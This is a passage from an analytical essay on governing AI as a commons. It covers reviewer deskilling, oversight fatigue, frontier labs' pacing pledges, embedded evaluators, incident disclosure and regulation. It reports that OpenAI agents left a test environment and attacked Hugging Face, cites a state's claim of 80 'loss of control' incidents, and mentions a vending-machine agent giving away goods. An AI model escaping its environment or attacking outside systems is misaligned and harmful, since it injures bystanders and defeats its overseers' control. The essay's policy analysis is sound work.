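| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
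| Had it write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as people without AI, or better. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations, and the groups were tiny. The experiment also covered only one library and lasted about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that complete whole tasks to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, but they did not test such agents.

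*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two larger trials that also suggest the way people use AI affects how much they learn. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but the students who had used it later scored 17 per cent lower than the others on an exam without it. In the other trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. AI could therefore help train reviewers if it coaches them while they do the work. But a junior employee with a deadline has reason to delegate the work to AI instead, since delegating was the fastest approach in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

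### Whether experts lose what they have

Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence on skill in experienced people, because clinics record how often each doctor finds a growth in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen during the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, which Budzyń and co-authors published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

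The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three phases, and inexperienced doctors in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

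This result does not refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided performance fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to people who oversee AI for a living, because they keep using it.

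Other studies also give reason for caution about general claims of decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI detection did better in their later examinations, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors that found no decline in unaided detection, but note that doctors improve with practice over such a period, which could hide a loss of skill.

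### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the strongest claim about skill loss, which is that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that an operator gets less practice as a machine does more, and so is less prepared for the rare failure that needs her. Someone supervising an AI agent has to approve a stream of actions she barely has time to understand, and eventually approves them out of habit.

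Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve plans that merely sound confident, training may produce more such plans, which reviewers then check even less.

Their remedies begin with the software. Developers could have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, require an explicit check before any consequential step, and group related actions so that people can review them together. Employers could schedule regular work without AI, rotate tasks and enforce breaks. Employers could also stop rewarding people for how many approvals they give, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

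Perhaps the most useful proposal for a commons is to plant known errors, or "canaries", in the AI's output. If an institution plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 35, it can estimate their detection rate, the d in Naito's model, at 70 per cent. This directly measures the shared resource, which is reviewers' ability to catch errors, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these measures from earlier research and have not tested them together. They acknowledge that tracking reviewers' speed and decisions is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The measures also take time. If an employer sets aside a tenth of its reviewers' hours for practice without AI, it needs 11 per cent more reviewers to do the same work, and a competitor that skips the practice avoids that expense.

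### Skills that people may not need

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Accounting software took over calculation and left accountants more time for tax strategy. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember a language's syntax. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that people may put the effort they save into harder problems and learn other things.

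Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are harder to adapt to than earlier tools. A person can judge a search engine's results once it returns them, but has to follow an agent's actions as they happen, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The researchers also think it is premature to assume that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.

The case for letting skills fade is sound where AI is reliable or another check catches its errors. It is weaker for the skills people use to notice that AI has failed, such as debugging, which suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A hospital that always uses AI may not care how many polyps its doctors find unaided, but it still needs them to notice the ones AI misses.

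### How skill regrows

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models shared knowledge as something like a fish stock, which recovers if enough fish remain to breed. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what her profession knows. If AI tells her how to treat the patient, she has less reason to make the effort, and the profession loses her contribution. In the model, shared knowledge can eventually disappear even though the AI's advice on individual cases is precise.

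Kallel and El Louadi simplify the process to one equation, in which G is the stock of knowledge and e is now people's effort:

next year's G = (1 − δ)G + λe

Each year a fraction δ of the stock of knowledge, G, is lost, and effort replaces some of it at a rate λ. Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1 and effort is 0.8, which keeps G at 0.8. AI then halves effort to 0.4, and G falls towards 0.4. After ten years G is 0.54, and it can still recover if people stop using AI. But suppose that once G is below 0.5, people know too little for learning to be worthwhile, and effort drops to 0.2 with or without AI. G falls below 0.5 in the fourteenth year, and after that giving up AI no longer restores it.

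These numbers are only illustrative, and such a tipping point occurs only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi stress that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure how strongly people respond, and that professional norms or curiosity could sustain effort. The evidence so far is indirect. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but programmers may have continued the same reasoning in private.

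In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability. Ide's model does include experts who teach the young, and in it automation can slow the growth of expertise without causing a collapse.

How quickly reviewers recover probably depends on what they have lost. An out-of-practice expert may recover within months, as the Norwegian trial suggests, but someone who never learned the skill needs years of training, usually from people who have it. The most serious danger is therefore that experts retire before teaching enough successors. AI coaching might reduce the number of teachers a profession needs, but nobody knows by how much.

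Waiting for signs of collapse would be risky. The most drastic remedy, which the MIT Stone Center attributes to the analysis by Acemoglu and colleagues, is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and prefer better ways to pool what people learn, which always helps in the original model.

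### A shared duty to train

Of Ostrom's principles, matching benefits to contributions addresses provision most directly. Like the labour that Törbel's cattle owners owed, a firm's training duty could grow with the number of reviewers it employs or the amount of work it sends to shared ones. A firm would either train its share of beginners or pay into a fund that refunds part of the cost to firms that train them. In the earlier example, a refund of 30 would reduce the cost of training from 100 to 70. The firm expects to get back 80, so it would train the reviewer.

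Public schemes already share such costs. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture programme refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. Silicon Continent also suggests that competitors could form training consortiums. Kellogg Insight describes an alternative in which trainees accept lower pay for longer after they qualify, but that puts the cost on them.

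The other principles would help prevent firms from evading such a duty. A firm could label ordinary work as training, so the fund should pay only when trainees pass a test without AI. The examiners should answer to all the contributing firms. Firms and reviewers would need to revise the test together as the necessary skills change. A firm that fell short could first get extra time, then pay a higher levy, and finally lose access to the shared reviewers. The duty could also include practice hours for experienced staff.

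Outsiders can count trainees and test results more easily than the minutes a firm spends on each review, so rival firms could monitor a duty to train reviewers more easily than a promise to review carefully. They would find it harder to agree on the expense, because each firm would pay now for reviewers who might not be ready for five years. A firm that doubts it will survive that long has little reason to join.

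## AI companies and adopters in 2025 and 2026

### A few developers and a million adopters

A few companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, while much of the economy competes to use them. Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, is much easier to meet among the developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a government can monitor a few frontier developers without first hiring a large staff, but would struggle to monitor smaller actors. He would also write rules for companies instead of individual models, because definitions of the most powerful models soon go out of date. Many would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier.

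Adopters are too numerous to list in the same way. In July 2026 about 22 per cent of American firms, or more than a million businesses, used AI.

Adopters also differ in how much of the harm from their own mistakes they bear. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude, Anthropic's model, ran a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and lost money over the month. It did better there after Anthropic improved the model and the oversight tools, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The owner of a vending machine bears such losses and can decide how much supervision is worth paying for without any agreement with other owners. When OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July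 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the harm fell on people who had no say in how OpenAI supervised its agents.

When outsiders bear the harm, adopters need some common rule, but a million firms cannot negotiate one together. They would have to act through smaller bodies, such as professions and trade associations, or accept safeguards that developers build into the products everyone buys. The Montreal Protocol similarly controlled CFC producers rather than refrigerator owners. How developers treat each other therefore also matters to adopters.

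### Who promised what, and who stayed outside

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives and asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls this situation a classic prisoner's dilemma.

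The label may be wrong, because the signers' statement implies only that a company loses by slowing down alone, which is also true in the coordination game that Hila described. If a company would rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead, it mostly needs good evidence that they will slow down too. If it would rather race ahead, such evidence only helps it choose when to race, and an agreement needs penalties. We can't tell from the letter which game the companies are playing, because employees may sincerely want a joint slowdown while investors want the lead.

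OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes its statement that the world may need to pace AI progress at some point and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the American government. None of this obliged any company to act. The Californian groundwater pumpers also turned to public authorities for help, but they had negotiated limits among themselves.

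On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him that capabilities must grow more slowly: AI was speeding up AI research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to verify its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

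*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised within a day that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, took a different view. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him as saying that a company should simply not release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. That is good advice where customers bear the harm and can buy elsewhere, but it protects bystanders less well. It also covers only release, so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which belonged to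 a model still under test.

The pledge was between two American companies, and the most important developers it left out were Chinese. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. The pledge does nothing to address that fear. It is also a narrow form of collective choice. Ostrom's principle gives a voice to most of the people who live under a rule, but this pledge came from one executive who wrote an essay and another who agreed to part of it.

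### Restraint that depends on having a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable, and in earlier versions Anthropic promised to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

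Conditional restraint can work well. Half the players in social dilemma experiments cooperate on condition that others do. Anthropic's condition, however, concerns its own lead rather than its rivals' actions. If two evenly matched companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can stop once each can check on the other. But neither will stop if each has promised to pause only when it is well ahead, even if both would prefer to. The leading companies are usually close together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the frontier lead changes hands about every seven weeks, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead will seldom take effect.

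There is still a case for the change. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careful company may lose influence without making anyone safer. A promise that the company would break under pressure is also worth little.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training each new model, during which it will not use the model to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Six weeks is nearly the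 average time between changes of lead, so the delay could lose Anthropic a period in the lead. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it gave up, since they don't know whether the company was otherwise ready to start.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that restraint can also benefit the company that practices it, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff gives companies a reason for some of the restraint that competition for customers discourages.

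Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but has doubts about it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. He also objects that a company racing for the lead to set an example makes others race harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and neither measures which effect is larger.

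### How long incidents stay hidden

Outsiders can't count an AI developer's safety checks the way Törbel's villagers counted cows. The delay between an incident and its disclosure gives a rough measure of how much outsiders can see. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that went back to April. In September, OpenAI disclosed a case from June involving Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and Google disclosed a case from May. The delays were roughly three to four months.

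The attack on Hugging Face became public much sooner. It took place between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face reported it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and had its own reasons to report it, so the news did not depend on OpenAI, just as air samples revealed CFC emissions that no government had declared. This is only one fast case against three slow ones, and companies need some time to establish what happened and warn the people affected. The measure also leaves out undisclosed incidents, of which there may be many. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though no court has yet tested that claim.

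Late discovery weakens an agreement even when discovery is certain. In the ten-firm example, a firm that breaks the quota gains 29.1 a week until the others notice and loses 20 a week after they retaliate. Let δ be the value it places on next week's earnings relative to this week's, and D the number of weeks before the others notice. Cheating then leaves the firm worse off only if

δ^D > 29.1 / (29.1 + 20) ≈ 0.593

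A δ of 0.6 is enough to keep the firm honest if discovery takes one week, but δ must be above 0.96 if it takes 13 weeks.

A firm that expects to be in business for years easily meets both conditions. But suppose a developer cares only about the time it spends in the lead, which it expects to last seven weeks on average. It then has about a one-in-seven chance of losing the lead in any week, which makes its δ about 0.86. Discovery would deter this developer if it came within three weeks, but not if it came after four. The payoffs are invented and few companies are that short-sighted, but the calculation gives an idea of how quickly monitoring would have to work. Of the four incidents, only the Hugging Face attack came to light within three weeks.

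### Scarce evaluators

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they do not have to wait for company announcements. By late 2026, the two companies that had promised to admit them had made the following arrangements.

| Evaluator | Developer | Announced size or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | – | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons |
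| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | – | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control |
| METR | OpenAI | – | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | Models during training |

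Some competing developers use the same evaluators. Two used METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and Google and Meta both used the contractor Irregular.

Confidentiality barriers keep evaluators from learning all they could by working at several companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from the METR team because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. These barriers protect trade secrets, but they divide a small pool of experts into smaller groups and make it harder for evaluators to compare companies, as a village guard who watched two pastures could compare them.

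Six people may also be too few for a large developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that evaluators with an employee's access also get as much to read as an employee. They have to follow internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, so some material will go unread. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

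AI evaluation seems to be limited less by money than by the number of trained evaluators and their access to information. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Organizations with money can hire evaluators away from other employers immediately, but the total number grows only as fast as new people learn the work. Extra staff also would not resolve the disputes described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which are over information that a company regards as a trade secret and an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

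### Whom the evaluators answer to

In the field studies, having monitors who answered to the users was the condition most strongly associated with success. AI developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR funds its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. AFP reports that critics still question METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that, at minimum, a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the evaluator's findings. Accenture could have trouble meeting the condition on other business because it helps companies deploy AI.

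A monitor's right to publish matters as much as its source of funding, because a monitor that reports only to the company it watches cannot reassure that company's rivals. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's final terms for METR give Anthropic no veto over publication. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, without revealing what the passage contained. SecureBio, by contrast, needs approval to publish.

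OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team whose access is "scoped" to what a particular investigation requires, but which has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot shorter than the average time between changes of lead. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does at least provide for dispute resolution, which is Ostrom's sixth principle, and it also covers conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

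Altman had promised to do the same as Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to a later agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's September promise. Altman made the promise in a day, and nobody had agreed on what would count as keeping it. Han and colleagues assume in their model of safety commitments that a partner can recognise a breach and respond in the next round, but here the partner would first have to argue about whether a breach had occurred.

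### Mild penalties, severe penalties and few between

The agreement with the White House has a similar weakness. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

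The accord has four layers, but it is only partly an example of Ostrom's nested institutions. Her layers joined small groups of users into larger ones, whereas three of the accord's four lie inside a single company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards, and these meetings could become a layer above the companies. The article also notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each of the six companies could pass a different test.

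The accord brought in companies that had made no promise two weeks earlier, including Nvidia, but it provides no penalty for a company that ignores it. The available sanctions are either mild, such as an evaluator publicly disputing a redaction or a critic pointing out an unfulfilled pledge, or severe, in the form of a lawsuit by a state. Ostrom's graduated sanctions would add steps in between, perhaps a deadline for repairs, then a more intrusive inspection, then a delay to the next release. Penalties also have to go beyond embarrassment where outsiders find few breaches and find them late, as in the ten-firm example.

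State laws may provide some of this oversight. According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and the Illinois bill, SB 315, provides for audits from 2028. A company can't refuse an audit that the law requires, though it still matters who selects and pays the auditor.

The European Union's AI Act applies to adopters of AI as well as developers. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the administration of justice. Adopters of these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to a legal definition of substantive human oversight. EU governments approved a delay in June 2026, so the duties begin in December 2027 for some types of system and in August 2028 for others.

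The duty will make many adopters look for qualified overseers at about the same time. They have more than a year to train people, but each has reason to leave the training to others. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act suits AI agents. Its rules are designed for products with stable risks and clear human roles, while agents act with little supervision and many will not count as high-risk. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which makes the Act more truly nested than the American accord, but unclear responsibilities could delay action. Governments also struggle to afford the technical expertise the work requires.

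### What competition law lets rivals agree

Villagers need the state to respect the rules they make for themselves, but AI companies face authorities whose job includes stopping rivals from agreeing to hold back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, reports real concern within frontier companies that working together could bring antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what is allowed.

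American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. They would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement to use a common test for dangerous AI behaviour. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it looks like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a pause that the companies could verify. A Lawfare article proposes that Congress create safe harbours for safety cooperation, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission meanwhile announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

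Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Europe has no equivalent waiver to grant. Constantin explains that the European Commission stopped issuing individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour since then for standards among competitors covers sustainability. Even with an American waiver, companies that operate in both places would therefore still run a legal risk in Europe.

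Companies have some ways around the problem. A company may generally copy what a rival does in public, as long as the two have not arranged it, so a public pledge and a public reply are probably safer than a private deal. Ball suggests that a government or an authorised private body could pass safety information between companies. A government could also impose a limit itself, and then the companies would not need to agree on anything.

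NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints that Amodei prefers to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. This standard should be easier to defend than an agreement to stop all training until a set date, because it holds back only models that lack the evidence. It also resembles the wintering rule at Törbel, since each company's freedom to expand would depend on the safety evidence it had already built up.

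Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious, though. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which spares small ones until they begin to catch up, when incumbents would most want to slow them down. Törbel's boundaries also favoured those already inside. An agreement on AI would be easier to trust if any qualified company could join and independent evaluators decided who had passed a checkpoint.

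### Weeks for pledges, years for laws

The table counts from Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 and divides the time by seven weeks, the average interval between changes of lead.

| Measure | Date | Weeks after the essay | Changes of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic announces METR's access | 15 October 2026 | 5 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI announces its four evaluators | 16 November 2026 | 9 | 1.3 |
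| First EU high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | 64 | 9 |
| Illinois audits | From 2028 | 68 or more | 10 or more |
| Remaining EU high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 | 99 | 14 |

The comparison makes the legislation look faster than it was, because legislators had started long before the essay. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will take effect more than six and a half years later. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

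Changes of lead are an imperfect measure of how fast the danger is growing, because two closely matched companies could swap places every month without either becoming much more dangerous. Even if lawmaking is slow, a law can stay useful if it avoids technical detail. The second part of Amodei's essay proposes that after training a much more capable model, a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Such a rule would still make sense after several generations of models. A company that waited voluntarily could expect to lose the lead at least once, whereas a law would delay every frontier company.

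### Several authorities or one

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that a government authorise several private bodies to certify developers and let them compete on their standards and methods of checking. Developers would join voluntarily, and in return the law would protect them from liability when customers misuse their systems. The arrangement is polycentric in Ostrom's sense. If one body's tests stopped working, developers and the government could see how the others did better.

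Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, including government supervision of the certifiers. But the government would then need enough expertise to recognise a lenient certifier, and its lack of expertise is one reason for not having it regulate directly.

Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion about voluntary membership. Diario TI reports that he now considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models, and regulators to have the power to block their training, internal use or release. He compares this to aviation, where aircraft must pass technical inspections. Although it does not make his argument wrong, he has a commercial interest in the outcome, because rules for everyone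 would spare Anthropic the competitive disadvantage of holding back alone.

The two positions are based on different assumptions about failure. In the earlier example of ten lakes, independent rules were clearly better as long as people could live with losing a few lakes. Now suppose that ten developers each have an independent one-in-five chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Under a single rule that either works for all ten or fails for all ten, the chance is 20 per cent.

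The case for many independent rules is strong where mistakes stay local, as when a software project sets its limit on pull requests too low and changes it the next week, but weak where one developer's failure can affect everybody. The calculation assumes that the single rule is no more likely to be wrong than each of the ten, which Ball would dispute. If a central regulator had a nine-in-ten chance of getting its rule wrong, the ten separate rules would be slightly safer.

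Both men combine public and private oversight. Ball would have a government supervise his private bodies, and Amodei would license private testers and let American states demand more than the federal minimum. They disagree mainly about whether a developer may stay out. Under Ball's scheme, a developer joins if protection from lawsuits is worth more than the cost of certification. One that expects few lawsuits, or that a disaster would bankrupt anyway, has little reason to join, and it may be the one that most needs oversight. Compulsory rules would cover such developers within one country, but not those beyond its borders.

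A law that required tests of every frontier model would increase demand for evaluators on the day it took effect, but the supply would depend on how many people had started training years before. A national agency would recruit from the same small group who now work at METR, Apollo Research and the developers themselves. It might not attract these people at all on ordinary government salaries, and if it paid well, it might leave the private evaluators with fewer staff.
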